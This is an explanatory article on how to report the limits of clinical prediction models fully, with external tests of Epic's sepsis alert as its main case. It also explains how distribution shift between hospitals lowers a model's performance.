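# Reporting the limits of predictive models

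## What does it mean to report a model's limits in full?

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to data, that turns information about a case into a predicted outcome or risk. In medicine, the Framingham score estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture from weak bones. Machine learning, in which software works out the rule from examples, has made new models quick and cheap to build. Researchers publish thousands of medical prediction models a year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for reporting such studies. They published at least 731 studies of covid-19 models in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

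Developers usually report one or two scores for a new model, averaged over a test set of cases they did not use to fit it. A model with a good average can still do badly for patients of a certain age, images from one make of scanner, or hospitals that organise their wards differently, and a reader who has only the average cannot tell. Reporting a model's limits in full means showing where its performance drops, by how much, and which cases nobody has checked.

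### From a score to an alert

A hospital might use a model to estimate whether a patient has a serious infection. The model takes inputs such as age, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. For the score to trigger any action, somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.2, above which the software alerts a nurse. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes using a threshold as a common way for applications to turn scores into actions.

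Suppose the hospital runs the model on 1,000 patients, and 50 of them turn out to have the infection. These figures are made up but not unusual.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 40 of the 50 ill patients, so its sensitivity is 80%. It left 855 of the 950 others unflagged, so its specificity is 90%. Although both figures are fairly high, only 40 of the 135 alerts the nurses receive are for patients who are ill. This share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). Roughly seven in ten alerts are false because healthy patients outnumber ill ones nineteen to one, so even a 10% error rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones.

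All of these figures are for one threshold. If the hospital lowered it, the model might catch 45 of the ill patients instead of 40 and raise 190 false alerts instead of 95. Deciding whether catching five more patients is worth 95 more false alerts means weighing patients' safety against nurses' time, which can't be done from the data alone. Collins and colleagues therefore want authors to explain why they chose any threshold, as well as report its value.

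AUROC, the score that developers of medical models quote most often, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The 50 ill patients and 950 others in the table form 47,500 pairs of one patient who is ill and one who is not. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a reader cannot work out from it how many alerts a nurse will get or whether the scores are calibrated, meaning accurate as risks. If they are, about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk should turn out to be ill.

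It also matters where the 1,000 patients came from. If they came from the hospital whose records the developers used to build the model, the test is an internal validation, even when no patient appears in both sets. If they came from another hospital or another population, it is an external validation. Machine-learning researchers also use "validation data" for the cases on which they tune a model before the real test, so Collins and colleagues prefer the word "evaluation". They add that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model, since a test result holds only for the people and place of the test.

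Finally, the model may perform differently in different subgroups of the 1,000 patients. A subgroup is any defined part of the population, such as an age band, a sex, the patients of one hospital, or people with a particular disease. If ten of the 50 ill patients were on dialysis, and the model flagged five of those ten and 35 of the other 40, its sensitivity would be 50% for the dialysis patients and nearly 88% for the others. The overall figure of 80% would be too high for the first group and too low for the second.

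### The parts of a complete statement

Many authors would deal with the dialysis patients in a single sentence near the end of the paper: the model may not generalise to other populations. That sentence is true of every model ever built. It names no population, and no observation could show it to be wrong. Compare a version that a reader could check, again with made-up figures and supposing a larger test:

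> The model misses a larger share of infections among patients on dialysis. Of 120 dialysis patients with the infection, it flagged 66, a sensitivity of 55% (95% confidence interval 46% to 64%), against 80% in all patients. The test took place in two hospitals and included nobody who has dialysis at home. A hospital that sees 20 infected dialysis patients a month should expect the model to miss about nine of them. Staff should not be reassured by the absence of an alert for these patients, and should order blood tests on the usual clinical signs.

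A full report of a model's limits includes five things: the group or condition in which the model does worse, the measured size of the effect with its uncertainty, what nobody tested, the likely consequence, and what the user should do. No single standard sets out all five in this form. The list combines items requested in several documents, some written for medicine and some for machine learning in general.

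The group or condition comes first because everything else depends on it. In *REFORMS checklist template*, a list of items for any study that uses machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues ask authors to name the population their claim is about and then the contexts in which they do not expect it to hold, because authors are best placed to know. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed a short standard document to accompany every released model, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) list instruments and surroundings alongside human groups. For example, a face detector's performance may depend on the camera's lens and on how dark or humid the surroundings are.

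A report should give the uncertainty around the size of the effect as well as the percentage. With five of ten dialysis patients flagged, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 19% to 81%. The model might be nearly useless for these patients or as good as it is for the rest. With 66 of 120 flagged, most of that doubt is gone. Collins and colleagues call for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, including those for key subgroups, but researchers often leave them out. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled papers on language and vision from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 26 gave error bars or any other measure of spread. Those were research papers, so the count is only indirect evidence about the documents that come with a product.

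Authors find it easiest to leave out what nobody tested, since there is no result to report. Mitchell and colleagues address this by asking the developer to list the factors likely to affect performance, then the factors actually evaluated, and to explain any difference between the two lists. In their example, a detector of smiling faces, the first list includes skin type, camera and lighting, while the second contains only age and gender, because the public photographs they used had no labels for the rest.

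Not everyone thinks such gaps belong in a paper. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed or surveyed 30 researchers in and around machine learning while designing *REAL ML*, a guide to writing about limitations. The researchers disagreed about "known unknowns", the things authors know they did not examine. One wanted every "I don't know" made explicit. Another compared speculative warnings to advice given to pregnant women, some of which, the participant said, lasted for decades before anyone tested it and found no risk. This objection is reasonable against guesses about harm but much weaker against a statement that the test included no home dialysis patients, which is not a prediction and lets readers decide how much the gap matters.

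General research guidance is most demanding about the consequences of a limitation. Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, written for medical educators, ask authors to describe each limitation's implications, including how likely and how large they are, along with the alternatives they rejected and the steps they took to reduce the problem. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, similarly ask for the direction and magnitude of the bias, and note that few authors give them. Readers need the direction to know whether to adjust the headline figure up or down. They can't tell from "The sample was small", but they can from "the test left out the sickest patients, so sensitivity on an intensive care ward is probably lower".

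Advice to the user appears mostly in documents about products. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the Canadian and British regulators, recommends disclosing known failure modes, patient groups that were underrepresented in the data, and situations where the inputs will not match the data used to develop the device. It also suggests telling hospitals how to run their own acceptance test. In the European Union, the law requires some of this. The European Commission's summary of *Article 13* of the AI Act lists limitations of performance among the things that instructions for high-risk systems must cover. The advice can be as short as one of Mitchell and colleagues' sample warnings, that a model is for black-and-white images only.

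Requiring every paper to have a limitations section does not by itself produce statements of this kind. Two large conferences on language technology, ACL and EMNLP, made the section compulsory from late 2022, and nearly every paper now has one. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,067 of these sections from 2020 to 2025. The median length has settled at around 140 words, while the average number of different kinds of limitation in a section has risen from 1.6 at ACL in 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP in 2025, so each kind gets less room. Admissions of limited scope, such as having tried only small models or only English, grew from about 30% of sections to over 65%. The analysis found no stated limitation in 90 papers from 2025. When Thaeprasit and colleagues read these sections, they found some that mention a gap only as future work. Such a section says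 that extending the work beyond A and B is left for the future, and the reader has to infer that the study covered only A and B.

In that analysis, a language model did the sorting by topic and was checked against human coders on a sample, so the figures cannot show how many of the sections give a measured effect. But 140 words is not much for three limitations, given that the example about dialysis patients alone takes around a hundred.

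Researchers describe limitations vaguely partly for lack of space and partly out of fear. Over half the participants in the study by Smith and colleagues worried that candour would get their papers rejected. One said that reviewers punish authors for naming too few limitations and also for naming too many. Ross and Bibler Zaidi think the fear is misplaced, at least in medical education, where reviewers often give an honest treatment of limitations as a reason to accept a paper. They also advise authors to keep to the limitations that matter most for the question at hand. By that advice, reporting limits "in full" means explaining each reported limit completely, and a report with four complete explanations is more useful to a hospital than one with twenty entries like "single institution, small sample".

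### Limits of the study, the model and the system

Authors use the word "limitation" for different things. Smith and colleagues define it as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may threaten the validity of its findings, and they distinguish it from the work's later effects on society. This definition covers limits of the study, which are not necessarily limits of the model. For example, a study with only ten dialysis patients can't measure the model's sensitivity in such patients precisely, but the model may still work well for them.

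A limit of the model lies in the model's own behaviour and would remain even if the test were flawless. For example, when the smile detector labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong far more often than when it gave other groups the same label. Such limits can change from one version to the next. Mitchell and colleagues also wrote a card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The program's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth treated them much more evenly. A statement of a model's limits therefore needs a version number, because it can go out of date when the model changes.

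The third kind of limit arises from the people and software around the model. If seven alerts in ten are false, nurses may stop answering them promptly, and then the 40 true alerts do less good than the table suggests. An alert that arrives after the doctor has already ordered antibiotics does no good, though it still counts towards sensitivity. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations of a learning method from evaluations of an application, in which the model sits inside an "ecosystem" of human agents and technical components, and they argue that research papers mostly provide the former. The toxicity card also lists a limit of this kind, that the program is not meant for fully automated moderation. The harm from a wrong score depends on whether a person reads it or the software deletes the comment automatically.

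The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More data will fix a limit of the study. A limit of the model requires retraining the model or not using it for the patients it fails, and a limit of the system requires the hospital to change who receives the alerts and when. An author who writes only "few dialysis patients were available" has reported a limit of the study and left readers to guess about the limits of the model. The boundaries are less clear in practice. The types of limitation that Smith and colleagues list for authors include operators who misread a model's results because they lack training, which has more to do with the hospital than with the validity of a finding.

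### Complete reporting and sound method

A complete report can describe poor work. A team might test its model on the same patients it used to build it, get an excellent AUROC, and describe all of this openly, but the result would still be close to worthless. Good work is also sometimes reported incompletely. If a team tests a model carefully in five hospitals but publishes the results without the alert threshold, nobody else can tell how many alerts to expect.

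Collins and colleagues state that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool". It covers what a study must report, and they refer readers who want to judge a study's quality to PROBAST, a separate instrument for assessing the risk of bias in prediction models. That judgment still depends on good reporting, because nobody can appraise a method that was never described, and poor reporting can hide flaws that would harm patients if a hospital adopted the model. Complete reporting also requires honesty. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the accuracy of a model card depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they doubt that any standard format could soon rule out misleading cards. They also recommend audits by outsiders.

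## What did outside tests of one hospital sepsis alert find?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have sepsis, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns staff before the illness is obvious.

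The most widely used sepsis alert software comes from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to a large share of American hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set. Researchers outside the company have tested two versions of the model. Their results differ from Epic's figures and also vary by hospital and method of calculation.

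### Version 1 in other hospitals

Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company's documentation gave this version's AUROC only as a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic recommends, the model flagged nearly one patient in five but missed two thirds of those who had sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). Its PPV was 12%. According to IHPI, staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have to evaluate eight people to find one case.

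Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. The threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on one, and a higher threshold would have reduced a sensitivity that was already only 33%. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported the same 183 patients as a weakness, because they made up only 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. The model flagged about 38 patients for each of the 183.

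Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's interval comes from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told IHPI that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model fitted to such data is trained to predict whether and when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given its definition of sepsis, but he thought that definition was not one that matters to hospitals or patients.

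### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so they learn nothing new when the score rises after the order. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores of this sort. They calculated its accuracy three times across 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, each time discarding more of the later scores and using the highest remaining score for each stay.

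| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

"Signs of treatment" here means orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model did no better than guessing on the scores from which a doctor could have learned something new.

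Leakage was probably not the only cause. A patient's record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by building a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded predictions made after treatment began. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied to some degree on clinicians' decisions. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said she suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

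Michigan is a single hospital, and the two studies there drew on overlapping years. Results from elsewhere were mostly poor too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the Michigan studies with results from nine other hospitals and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the bottom of Epic's interval. Because they varied so much, the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Among the nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

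Timing was a problem in Houston as well. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits during 2023, when the alerts were live. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. When sepsis at any point in the visit or hospital stay counted, sensitivity was 41.5% and PPV was 31.4%, but that wider count includes alerts that were too late to help. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

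The best evidence in the model's favour comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Emergency patients there got antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, when staff could see the model's warnings than under usual care. The warnings also went to pharmacists, so the result reflects the whole arrangement as much as the model. A model that ranks patients poorly may still help some of them if its alerts reach someone who acts quickly. Not every hospital saw the benefit, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

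### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of version 1's single formula, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 healthcare organisations still had version 1, so the older results are still relevant to patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Atlanta, and MetroHealth. All four had tuned the model first. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each site and used it to calculate the other figures.

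| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one score per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, one score per stay | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PPV, each prediction over the next four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, on every measure and at every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14. These figures are a better comparison than Michigan's 0.63 from 2021, because the Michigan study covered only patients admitted to hospital, while the new one included people who went home from the emergency department. Some of the improvement may come from the tuning, but no site ran version 2 without it, so Wong and colleagues could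 not say how the untuned model would have done.

Outside testing supported Epic's own figures this time. The company had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and only Michigan's result was lower, by 0.01. The new version also seems to depend less on what doctors have already decided. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

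Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, where it ran without showing its scores to staff. Removing the scores that followed a blood culture or an antibiotic order made little or no difference. Removing those that followed the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75, so the model may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions.

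If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37 (see the table), its sensitivity would fall below 60%, and if Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, its staff would get many more alerts. A hospital therefore can't take a threshold from a published study, even one that used the same version of the same product.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit unless the results of a complete blood count are available, because the scores vary too much without them. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour with no blood count, which removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The sensitivity of 60% applies only to the remaining cases. If the excluded patients counted as missed, sensitivity would be about 42% at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognised many of these patients without the model, but a hospital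 can't expect it to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases.

The labels also depend on treatment. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counted as free of sepsis. If the model did not flag that patient, the study recorded a correct result.

### One score per stay or every score

The PPV in the table falls from 0.13 to 0.26 per hospital stay to only 0.02 to 0.04 when the researchers judge each prediction separately over the next four hours. Both rows use the same scores and threshold, but they differ in the unit of counting and the time limit. Much of the fall comes from the time limit. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction over the whole hospital stay, PPV was again between 0.13 and 0.26, and only Emory's was clearly lower than its figure per stay (0.14 against 0.25).

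Version 2 gives a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for two days gets nearly 200 scores. Most medical studies use a patient-level evaluation, which reduces these to one number per stay, usually the highest, and tests whether the model ever flagged the patient before sepsis began. A prediction-level evaluation checks every score against whether sepsis follows within a set time.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran patient-level and prediction-level evaluations on the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where Version 2 was running silently and without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. The PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means the number of false alerts for each true one rose from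 about six to 24.

In the patient-level analysis at Tufts, the researchers used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis, or from the whole stay if not. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

A hypothetical patient arrives on Monday with a score of 40, which sets off an alert. By evening her score has fallen to 10. Early on Thursday it rises to 30 for fifteen minutes and drops back, and at noon she develops sepsis. The patient-level method includes only Thursday morning's scores, so the 30 counts as a success. Monday's false alert is left out because it was outside the window. Thursday's low scores are also ignored, though a doctor who checked her chart at eleven that morning would have seen one of them and perhaps felt reassured.

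Choosing the window requires knowing when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance. The window also means that false alerts on earlier days count against the model only in patients who never develop sepsis.

The length of the stay also affects the AUROC. At Tufts the median stay without sepsis was 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores, while an eight-hour window before sepsis can hold 32. If the model produced only random numbers, the highest of those 51 scores would belong to the patient with sepsis 32 times out of 51. The AUROC for pairs of patients like these would therefore be 0.63, even though the scores contained no information about sepsis. The real effect is hard to calculate, because scores from the same patient resemble one another, which weakens it, and a patient without sepsis who stays for a week has more than 32 scores, which lowers the AUROC. Tuttle and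 colleagues conclude that these features together tend to inflate the AUROC, and that the result does not correspond to any decision a clinician has to make.

The prediction-level method also has weaknesses. Its results depend on how far ahead the tester looks, and it can count a patient's score staying above the threshold for three hours as twelve alerts, while a nurse might see it as one. A hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay may reasonably care more about the patient-level figure. But the prediction-level figure is much closer to what a doctor will experience with a pop-up that calls for immediate action.

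### Muting the alerts

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts about the same patient for a few hours to reduce interruptions to staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the prediction-level AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They attribute the drop to early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and silence the alerts that would have come closer to onset.

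Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing the alert for eight hours after it fires, and they recommend doing so. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of those that remained were false. The two results are compatible because one team counted interruptions and the other measured how well the remaining alerts picked out the right patients. Neither simulation can show what a nurse would do. Muting an alert at six would do little harm if a nurse who was alerted at noon is still watching the patient, but it could do a lot of harm if the nurse dismissed the noon alert as false.

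### Why the prediction-level results disagree

The AUROC of 0.62 at Tufts is far below the prediction-level results elsewhere. The four health systems had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predictions four hours ahead and 0.75 to 0.85 for twelve hours ahead, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 at eight hours. The studies differ in at least four ways.

The time horizon is the easiest explanation to rule out. Tufts used an eight-hour horizon, which falls between the four and twelve hours used at other sites. At those sites, the longer horizon barely changed the AUROC. Mass General Brigham also used eight hours and got a high AUROC.

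Local tuning and the definition of sepsis are more plausible causes. Tufts was the only one to use the model as Epic supplies it. It also identified organ damage with qSOFA, a quick bedside score, while Wong and colleagues used the fuller SOFA scale, which includes laboratory results. Definitions can matter a good deal. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores, the patient-level AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94.

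However, the patient-level result at Tufts was 0.86, in the middle of the range from the other sites. It should have been lower if tuning or the definition were the main reason. The main reason is probably how the Tufts team averaged its results. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and gave more weight to hours with more patients, so they compared each patient only with others at the same stage of their stay. The other studies report one AUROC across all predictions. That raises the AUROC, because high scores and sepsis are both more common in the first hours of a visit than in the days that follow. None of the studies tried both calculations on the same scores, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

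The prediction-level PPVs differed much less than the AUROCs. They were 3% to 5% over twelve hours in the four health systems and about 4% over eight hours at Tufts. Regardless of which AUROC is more accurate, more than nine in ten alerts were not followed by sepsis within those time windows.

### Older patients

The AUROC at Tufts also differed greatly by age, which the overall figure doesn't show. These figures are at the patient level, with an alert at a score of 25 or above.

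| Age | Stays | Cases of sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.87 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 0.86 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 0.75 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |

Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays but more than half of the sepsis cases. The model was least accurate at ranking patients in this age group by risk. It flagged nearly a third of those who did not have sepsis (a specificity of 67.8%), which accounted for about six in ten of all false alerts. In patients under 34, it produced few false alerts but missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases. That group had only 54 cases, so the model's sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%.

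The headline AUROC of 0.86 is higher than the figure for older patients partly because it includes many easy comparisons, such as ranking a healthy 25-year-old with a sprained ankle below a sick 80-year-old. The results at Mass General Brigham show a similar effect. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters, two thirds of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. When each prediction was evaluated separately, the model did best in the emergency department (0.90), less well on ordinary wards (0.82) and worst in intensive care (0.76).

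Wong and colleagues also checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance broadly followed the rate of sepsis in each group. That may explain the result in older patients, who have the highest rate, but it does not reduce the number of false alerts on a ward where most patients are over 70.

A hospital thinking of switching on version 2 could use a statement like the following, which combines the Tufts results with the first-hour exclusions from the four health systems:

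> We tested version 2 without local tuning, at a threshold of 25, in three hospitals of one health system in 2024. It ranked patients over 69 less accurately (AUROC 0.75, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.77) than all patients together (0.86). It flagged 32% of the older patients who did not have sepsis and missed 33% of those who did. Hospitals can expect about six false alerts for each true one in this age group if they count each stay once, or about 24 across all ages if they count every alert and look eight hours ahead. The model has no reliable score in the first hour of a visit without a blood count, and in four other health systems 10% to 30% of sepsis cases began in that gap. We did not test whether the alerts reduce deaths, or whether local tuning improves the results in older patients. Before switching on the alerts, we recommend that hospitals run the model on their own patients, check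 those over 69 separately, and choose a threshold from the results. Staff should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient does not have sepsis.

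## Why does a model perform differently where it is used?

A model's performance can change between testing and use because the patients, equipment or working practices are different. It can also fall because the model relied on a cue that worked only in the training data, or because its original score was wrong. A hospital needs to know which of these happened, since more data will fix only some of them.

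### Three kinds of change

Call the inputs a model receives about a patient X, and the outcome it predicts, such as an infection, Y. P(X, Y) is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs in a particular hospital. There are two ways to break it down:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The vertical bar means "given". P(X) is the mix of patients who arrive, and P(Y | X) is the risk of infection for a patient with particular inputs, which the model estimates. In the second version, P(Y) is how common the infection is, and P(X | Y) is the mix of inputs among patients with the infection and among those without it. A distribution shift is a difference in P(X, Y) between the data used to build or test a model and the data it is later used on.

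In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the risk for any given patient stays the same. This happens when a hospital opens a ward for the elderly, or when a skin clinic marks patients' skin before surgery. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a commercial melanoma detector that researchers tested on the same skin lesions before and after marking them with a surgical pen. Its specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marking, although the marks did not affect which lesions were cancerous.

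Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, P(Y), while ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. For example, if an influenza model is tested in January and used in July, far fewer of the patients will have influenza in July.

The third kind is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), often called concept shift. For example, troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Older blood tests for it were rarely positive except after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests are positive in other conditions too. A model built on the old tests will therefore overestimate the risk for a patient whose new test is positive. Changes in treatment can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues cite a cardiovascular risk model whose predictions matched the observed rates less closely over the years, probably because more people were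 taking statins.

The three kinds overlap, because both versions of the formula describe the same P(X, Y). If influenza becomes rarer and nothing else changes, a patient with a fever and a cough is less likely to have it, so P(Y | X) has changed too. It can also be hard to tell a change in patients from a change in record-keeping. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care got worse when the hospital replaced its data software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Once the researchers adjusted the inputs, the model worked with both the old and new software.

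### The same model where illness is rarer

In the table of 1,000 patients, 5% had the infection. Suppose a second hospital uses the same model at the same threshold, but only 1% of its patients have the infection. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, the table becomes:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alert | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

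The PPV has fallen from about 30% to about 7.5%. Nurses still get 107 alerts, compared with 135 before, but only eight are for patients who are ill. AUROC has not changed, because it does not depend on how common the illness is. A report that gave only AUROC, sensitivity and specificity would look the same for both hospitals.

The risk scores are also wrong at the second hospital. A patient with a calibrated score of 20% at the first hospital has odds of infection of 1 to 4. The overall odds of infection are 1 to 19 at the first hospital and 1 to 99 at the second, so the second hospital should multiply the patient's odds by 19/99, which gives a risk of about 4.6%. The correction requires only the infection rate at each hospital and doesn't change the ranking of patients.

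All of this assumes that P(X | Y) is the same in both places, meaning that ill patients look equally ill in both and the others are equally healthy, but it often differs. A hospital with few infections may see them earlier, when the signs are fainter, and if sensitivity fell to 60%, the PPV would be under 6%. But its other patients may be healthier and easier to tell apart from the ill ones. If that raised specificity to 95% and sensitivity stayed at 80%, the PPV would be about 14%. The sepsis alert at Mass General Brigham likewise had a higher AUROC when the test data included emergency patients who went home.

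The assumption also fails if the two hospitals define the illness differently. When American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnostic codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%, according to an analysis of insurance claims cited by Finlayson and colleagues. A team that scaled its predicted risks to match would have been correcting for a change in how illnesses were coded, rather than a change in patients' health.

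### Splitting a drop into its parts

One model for predicting the outcome of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one. From these two figures alone, the developers cannot tell whether the public hospital's patients had outcomes that were harder to predict or whether similar patients had different outcomes there. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose a way to distinguish between these explanations.

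Their method compares the model's errors at the two places for patients with the same inputs. This is impossible for any kind of patient that appears at only one place, so the method constructs a shared population, made up mostly of the kinds that are common at both. Here is a made-up example with only two kinds of patient.

| | Share at hospital A | Share at hospital B | Share in shared population | Error rate at A | Error rate at B |
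|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 70 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% | 15% | 20% |

The overall error rate is 7% at hospital A and 18% at hospital B, a rise of 11 percentage points. This rise has three parts. Applying A's error rates to the shared population gives 10%, so three points come from a mix with more of the patients for whom the model already often made errors at A. Applying B's error rates to the same population gives 15%, so five points come from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Moving from the shared population to B's own patients raises the error rate to 18%, and these last three points come from patients who are common at B but were rare at A. In total, the mix of patients accounts for six points and the changed relation for five.

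When there are more than two kinds of patient, each kind gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p is its share of patients at one hospital and q is its share at the other. Real patients have too many inputs to sort into kinds, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which place each person came from. They then give more weight to people who could plausibly have come from the other place.

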